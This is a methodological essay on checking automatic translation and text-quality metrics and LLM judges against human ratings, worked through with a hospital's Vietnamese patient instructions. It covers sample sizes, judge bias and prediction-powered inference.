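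They then tested eight models on 11 rating tasks. For SummEval's fluency ratings, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one standard measure of agreement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo increased the error in that estimate by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one of the other tasks, the model that ranked first on the same measure also gave the best estimate.

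The size of these effects is uncertain. The existing data contained only forced-choice answers from people, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often a rater who chose one answer would also have accepted the other, and they varied that assumption. The judge models could be tested both with a forced choice and with the option to accept both answers. On fluency, the estimated probability that a judge that chose the negative answer would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. The models are now out of date, but the objection doesn't depend on which models are used.

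The simplest remedy is to add a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option. Where that isn't possible, raters can mark every answer they consider reasonable. For ratings already collected, asking both kinds of question about 100 items was enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete data. The 2026 retest doesn't resolve the problem, because it too compares one answer from each person with one answer from the judge.

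## Checking a metric on the texts it will be used for

A WMT figure for how well a metric agrees with human ratings applies to the texts, systems and raters in that test. Anyone who wants to use the metric elsewhere can have people rate a sample of the output they want to evaluate and compare those ratings with the metric's scores. Surveys of published papers suggest that researchers seldom do this.

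Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems. Of these, 74.3% used BLEU alone, without another metric or human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020 the share was 82.1%. Researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics during that decade, but 89% of them never appeared in a translation paper at the conferences surveyed, except in the papers that proposed them. An example from WMT's 2020 Japanese-to-English test shows the risk of relying on BLEU alone. The NiuTrans system scored 1.1 BLEU points above Tohoku-AIP-NTT, a gap that most researchers would treat as a real improvement. But Tohoku-AIP-NTT scored slightly higher on chrF, and human raters ranked it first.

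*Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to counting how often authors validate metrics on their own data. It found 634 uses of automatic metrics in 102 papers from 2023. The papers' authors gave no reason for choosing the metric in 76.9% of these uses, and said they were following earlier work in another 10.3%. They gave correlation with human judgement as a reason in only five cases. About half the papers had both automatic scores and human ratings, but only a minority of these compared the two, even informally. Some authors may have wanted the metric and the raters to measure different things, but readers can't tell when the choice isn't explained.

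Benchmarks for language models appear to do somewhat better. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 benchmarks by 29 experts. Of these, 53.4% came with some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. This count is generous because it includes benchmarks whose authors only argued that their design captured users' intentions better. Language-model judges did at least some of the scoring for 17.1% of the benchmarks, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

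### Borrowed rankings and agreeing judges

Developers without ratings of their own often rely on a metric's rank in someone else's test. For *Quantize, Qualify, Rerank* (August 2026), Gowda compressed Google's Gemma 3 12B for WMT's model compression task and needed to know whether storing its weights in 4 bits instead of 16 had made its translations worse. Gowda resampled the 1,121 test passages 4,000 times to see how stable each metric's results were. The 16-bit model scored better than one of the 4-bit versions in 100% of the resampled tests on MetricX, 48% on COMET and 5% on BLEURT. MetricX and BLEURT therefore ranked the two models in opposite orders in almost every resampled test.

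Gowda relied mainly on MetricX because it had been in the top group at WMT in 2024. This was sensible, but WMT's raters had never seen these translations, as Gowda acknowledges, so the ranking doesn't show that MetricX measures their quality accurately. The consistency of MetricX's results doesn't show this either, because a metric biased against some harmless effect of compression would be just as consistent.

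Another substitute is agreement between two automatic judges. *Can AI Draw Science?* (Chen, 2026) tests image generators on scientific figures, such as diagrams of cell signalling. GPT-4o and a Gemini model scored 46 images for correctness, structure and use of the discipline's drawing conventions, and their scores correlated at 0.58 to 0.63. Chen planned to collect ratings from at least three people per image but had not finished when the paper appeared. Chen says the scores should not count as calibrated measurements until those ratings are complete.

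Agreement between judges can't replace those ratings because the judges may share a bias. Suppose each judge's score is the sum of three independent parts: the quality of the figure, an error that both judges make (such as overrating tidy layouts), and an error that only that judge makes. The table shows three cases in which the correlation between the judges' scores is the same.

| Variance from quality | Variance from shared error | Variance from own error | Correlation between judges | Correlation with quality |
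|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0 |

In the last row, the judges agree just as well, but their scores are unrelated to quality. In Chen's test, the images also came from three systems with very different average scores (0.98, 0.80 and 0.64 for correctness). Part of the correlation may therefore exist only because both judges scored one system's images much higher than the others'.

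### Designing the check

*On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (Wei, 2019) sets out best practices for researchers who validate metrics for general use. A hospital with one decision to make can run a smaller study, but it has to design the study around that decision. To choose a system, it needs a metric that agrees with human judgments when comparing outputs for the same source text. To pick pages for checking, it needs that agreement across different source texts. To apply a cut-off, it needs the scores themselves to be accurate.

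The hospital should then draw instructions at random from those it sends to patients and translate them with the versions of both systems that it would actually use. Old leaflets that already have a Vietnamese translation would be more convenient, but they are probably the most polished and general ones, and the systems may have seen them in training. Researchers often choose convenient data too. In the survey by Bean and colleagues, more than a quarter of the benchmarks took at least some of their items from readily available data, and only 17.1% used any random sampling.

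At least two nurses should rate the same translations, without seeing the metric's scores or which system produced which text. Suppose they prefer the same translation for 80% of the instructions, and the metric agrees with a single nurse on 74%. 80% is then a realistic level of agreement to expect. Comparing the metric with one nurse at a time keeps the test fair, because the average of several nurses' ratings is easier to agree with. The alternative annotator test is a more formal version of this comparison. If the nurses hardly agree with each other, the hospital should first find out why, since they may be applying different standards.

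An overall figure can hide a failure on the texts that matter most. If a fifth of the instructions concern doses, the 74% could combine 79% agreement on the other instructions with 55% on doses, which is little better than a coin toss. The hospital should therefore calculate agreement separately for doses, for each ward and for any other group in which mistakes are especially harmful.

To check whether a given metric score reflects the same quality for each system, the hospital can group each system's translations by score and average the nurses' ratings in each group. If translations with COMET scores between 0.80 and 0.85 have an average rating of 78 for system A and 66 for system B, one cut-off can't suit both. A cut-off also tends to look better on the ratings used to choose it than on new ones, so the hospital should choose it on half of the rated pages and use the other half to count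 how many bad translations would pass.

The results apply only to the systems in the study. The hospital needs new ratings if the supplier updates a system, especially if the supplier starts tuning it to the metric, or if the hospital changes the metric, the software version or a judge's prompt. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how judges age.

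### How many ratings it takes

If the true agreement rate is p, and a 95% confidence interval should extend no more than d on either side of the estimate, the number of independent items needed is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For p = 0.8 and d = 0.05, this is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246 items. A margin of 0.10 takes 62 items, and a margin of 0.03 takes 683.

With two systems and two nurses, 250 instructions require 1,000 ratings, or 15 to 22 hours of work at the professional translators' pace. But 250 may not be enough for every question the hospital has:

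- **Items from the same document are not independent.** A leaflet full of abbreviations can cause the same mistake in every line. If lines come in leaflets of ten, and the correlation between lines in the same leaflet is 0.1, the hospital needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many lines, or about 470. One line from each of 246 leaflets would be just as precise.
- **Each subgroup needs its own sample.** With 40 dosage instructions, the margin around an agreement rate of 0.8 is 12 points. The hospital can rate extra dosage instructions, as long as it gives them their proper weight in the overall figure.
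- **Small differences are hard to confirm.** Suppose that on 30% of the items, either the two nurses agree or the metric agrees with the first nurse, but not both. The margin for the difference between the two agreement rates is then 1.96 × √(0.30/246), about 7 points. The gap between 80% and 74% could still be chance.

A study that uses a correlation instead of an agreement rate needs a similar number of items. *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes* (2024) quotes a simulation study by Schönbrodt and Perugini, who concluded that fewer than 150 observations are rarely justified and recommended close to 250 for typical research. A measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.28 to 0.67 with 60 items, and about 0.40 to 0.59 with 250.

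A random sample may contain too few rare errors to show whether the metric detects them. If one instruction in a hundred contains a dangerous dose, a random sample of 250 will contain only two or three such errors. The hospital can instead test the metric on correct translations in which it has planted wrong doses, and on real cases collected from past corrections. Even if the metric flags all of 20 real cases, it could still be missing up to about 14% of such errors.

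### Why a high agreement rate is not enough

Suppose an automatic judge marks every translation as acceptable or unacceptable. The nurses accept 80% of system A's translations and 70% of system B's. The judge agrees with them on 90% of the translations from each system, but its mistakes go in opposite directions. It rejects some of A's good translations and accepts some of B's bad ones:

| System | Accepted by nurses | Agreement with nurses | Accepted by judge |
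|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| B | 70% | 90% | 80% |

The judge ranks the two systems in the wrong order, and more translations wouldn't help. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge with an agreement rate of r can be biased by up to 1 − r in either direction. Without more information about the judge's mistakes, its ranking of two systems is reliable only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 20 points here.

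This can also happen with real models. Dorner and colleagues graded the ten best models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, using Llama 3 70B's answers instead of the correct ones. Although Llama 3 70B gets 79% of the questions right, the resulting ranking was very different from the one based on the correct answers. A judge's errors can depend on which system it is grading, so its bias has to be measured separately for each system. Once the hospital has random samples of rated translations from both systems, it can measure the bias for each and subtract it from that system's score.

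### Combining the scores and the ratings

Suppose system A has translated 5,000 instructions, and the metric's scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, average 82. The nurses rate a random 100 of the translations. Their ratings average 71, while the metric's scores for the same 100 average 80, so the metric scores them 9 points too high on average. Subtracting 9 from the metric's average for all 5,000 gives 82 − 9 = 73.

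The nurses' ratings alone would have given 71. The combined estimate is higher because the metric's average was 2 points lower on the rated translations than on the full set, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than usual.

This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. If f is the metric's score and y the human rating, the estimate is

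(average of f over all items) + (average of y − f over the rated items)

The method requires no assumptions about how the metric works. If the metric is biased, the second term corrects the bias on average. If the metric is merely noisy, however, the correction adds noise of its own, and the result can be less precise than the ratings alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by adding a weight λ:

(average of y over the rated items) + λ × (average of f over all items − average of f over the rated items)

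With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the ratings, and with λ = 1 it is the same as before. In the example, λ = 0.5 gives 71 + 0.5 × 2 = 72.

The best weight follows from the variance. If there are many more unrated items than rated ones, the metric's average over all items is almost exact, so the uncertainty comes from averaging y − λf over the n rated items:

Var(estimate) ≈ [Var(y) − 2λ Cov(y, f) + λ² Var(f)] / n

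This is smallest when its derivative with respect to λ is zero, which happens at

λ = Cov(y, f) / Var(f)

Putting this value back into the formula gives

Var(estimate) ≈ [Var(y) − Cov(y, f)² / Var(f)] / n = (1 − ρ²) × Var(y) / n

where ρ is the correlation between the metric's scores and the ratings. Ratings alone would have a variance of Var(y)/n. Using the metric as well is therefore equivalent to having 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many ratings.

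| Correlation | 100 ratings are worth | Ratings saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 133 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 196 | 49% |
| 0.8 | 278 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 526 | 81% |

The weight matters most for weak metrics. If scores and ratings have the same spread and a correlation of 0.3, a fixed weight of 1 makes the variance 40% higher than with ratings alone, while the best weight makes it 9% lower.

The table assumes an unlimited supply of unrated items. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the formula for a limited supply. With n rated and N unrated items, the factor is 1 − ρ² × N/(n + N). At a correlation of 0.8, 100 ratings are worth 236 if there are 900 unrated translations, and 147 if there are 100. The paper also points out that if ratings rise steeply at low scores and level off at high ones, replacing each score with the average rating at that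 score can save more ratings than a straight-line correction.

### Conditions for a valid estimate

The rated items must be a random sample of the items the estimate is about. If the nurses rated only pages that had already drawn complaints, the metric's scores would probably exceed their ratings by more than usual, and subtracting that gap from the overall average score would underestimate the system's quality. The hospital can rate a larger share of some groups of pages than others if it chooses pages at random within each group and weights the groups by their true size.

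The metric must also not be trained on the ratings used to correct it. If it is, its errors on those items will be unusually small, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the confidence intervals will be too narrow. A hospital that retrains COMET on some of its nurses' ratings should set others aside for the estimate.

To compare two systems, A and B, the hospital can apply the same method to differences. For each instruction, y becomes the nurses' rating of A's translation minus their rating of B's, and f becomes the corresponding difference in metric scores. The relevant correlation is now between these differences, and it can be much lower than the correlation over single translations if metric scores mostly reflect how hard each instruction is to translate.

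Gao and colleagues tested this on six WMT data sets from 2022 to 2024 in which people had rated every translation, so the true difference between any two systems was known. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 passages with their ratings and 800 whose ratings they ignored. The 95% confidence intervals based only on GEMBA, a language model prompted to score translations, were very narrow but contained the true difference about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined metric scores with human ratings contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

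Rating both systems on the same passages also helped. Using different passages for each system raised the variance of the human-only estimate in nearly every comparison, and more than doubled it on average in the three data sets with MQM ratings.

The usual significance test can be unreliable with few ratings because it estimates both the variance and the best weight from the same small sample. In simulations with small samples and extreme values, it too often found a difference when none existed. Gao and colleagues recommend a permutation test for such cases, which rarely gives false positives but is slightly less likely to detect a real difference.

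### How much human work a metric saves

The first attempt to reduce the number of human ratings of generated text in this way saved only 7% to 13% of them. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) used control variates, an older statistical technique that involves nearly the same calculation. The paper combined about 10,000 human judgements of news summaries and answers to questions with BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and a measure of sentence similarity.

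The metrics were weak. For one question-answering system, ROUGE-L had a correlation of only 0.31 with the human judgements of single answers. But noise in the ratings was just as important. If γ is the variance of the raters' noise divided by the variance of true quality, and ρ is now the metric's correlation with the noise-free average rating, each rating is worth

(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

ratings without the metric. For overall summary quality, γ was 1.0, so the noise varied as much as the quality did. A metric with a correlation of 0.5 would then make 100 ratings worth 114, and even a perfect metric would only double their value. This agrees with the earlier table, because noise lowers the correlation one actually observes. A metric can't predict a rater's random errors, so it can't help to average them out.

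Chaganty and colleagues reduced γ from 1.0 to 0.36 by having people correct each summary and counting the edits, instead of asking for a score from 1 to 3. This increased the savings but also changed what they were measuring, because a summary with one wrong number needs only one edit, however serious the error.

To check the metric with this formula, the hospital needs two nurses to rate the same translations. Afterwards, when it estimates a system's average quality, it should have each nurse rate different translations. A second rating of the same translation reduces only the rater noise, while a rating of a new translation also reduces the chance that the sample is unusually good or bad.

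Today's metrics are much better than those of 2018, but their usefulness is also limited when the systems they evaluate are good. Dorner and colleagues studied yes-or-no judgements and proved that if a judge agrees with the correct verdicts no more often than the evaluated system gets its task right, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the value of each rating. In their experiments, the gain was usually smaller, and it was larger only when strong models judged a much weaker one.

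A high agreement rate doesn't help. Suppose the nurses accept 95% of a system's translations, and a judge rejects 5% at random. The judge has the same acceptance rate as the nurses and agrees with them on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the translations, but its verdicts are uncorrelated with theirs and save no work. The limit doesn't apply when judging is clearly easier than the task itself, which could be true of a narrow check, such as whether the dose in a translation matches the source.

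Gao and colleagues rank metrics by this saving, using a measure they call the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. For each pair of systems, they square the correlation between human and metric score differences across passages, then average over all pairs. A ratio of 0.4 means that the metric saves about 40% of the human ratings on average. The ratio also separates metrics better than soft pairwise accuracy does. On WMT's 2022 English-to-German data, the ratio differed significantly between metrics in 412 of the 465 pairs, compared with 306 for soft pairwise accuracy.

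The hospital could calculate this ratio for several metrics from its own 250 instructions and keep the metric with the best ratio. But it should not use the ratio to choose a metric for scoring translations without human ratings. Squaring removes the sign, so a metric that always scored the worse translation higher could still get a perfect ratio. That is harmless in the combined estimate, because λ would be negative.

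### Validation without human ratings

Many languages and tasks have no human ratings and no budget for collecting them. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* proposes replacing the ratings with artificial data. A language model rewrites a correct text at six levels of alteration, from harmless paraphrase to severe fabrication, and a good metric's scores should fall as the level rises.

The paper tested the idea on data sets with human ratings. It ranked seven metrics, most of them in several configurations, first by how well they followed the damage levels and then by their correlation with the human ratings. The table shows the rank correlations between the two rankings across three rewriting models and two kinds of prompt.

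| Task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions in Czech | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Translation, Czech to Ukrainian | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Translation, English to Czech | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Translation, English to Icelandic | 0.27 | 0.51 |

The artificial data worked well for the Czech answers. The high values for Ukrainian are partly an accident, because ROUGE's default software discards Cyrillic letters. ROUGE therefore ranked low in both rankings, which made them look more alike. For news summaries, the correlation depended on the rewriting model. It was 0.04 for one model and 0.83 for another when both received examples in the prompt. A user without human ratings could not tell which model to trust.

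The main objection is that artificial errors may not resemble the ones real systems make, as Goyal and Durrett found with summaries. A model prompted to make a severe error might replace a medicine with an unrelated one, while a current translation system is more likely to mistranslate an abbreviation on a ward's discharge form. The damage levels also cover a much wider range of quality than two good systems do, so a metric that separates a paraphrase from an invention may be unable to show which of two fluent translations is better.

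A synthetic test also doesn't show how the metric scores particular systems, so it can't reveal the kind of bias that reversed the order of A and B. The paper concedes that a new task or language may need a small set of human ratings to confirm that the method works there. For the hospital, artificial errors are most useful before the nurses start, to rule out metrics whose scores hardly change when the dose changes.
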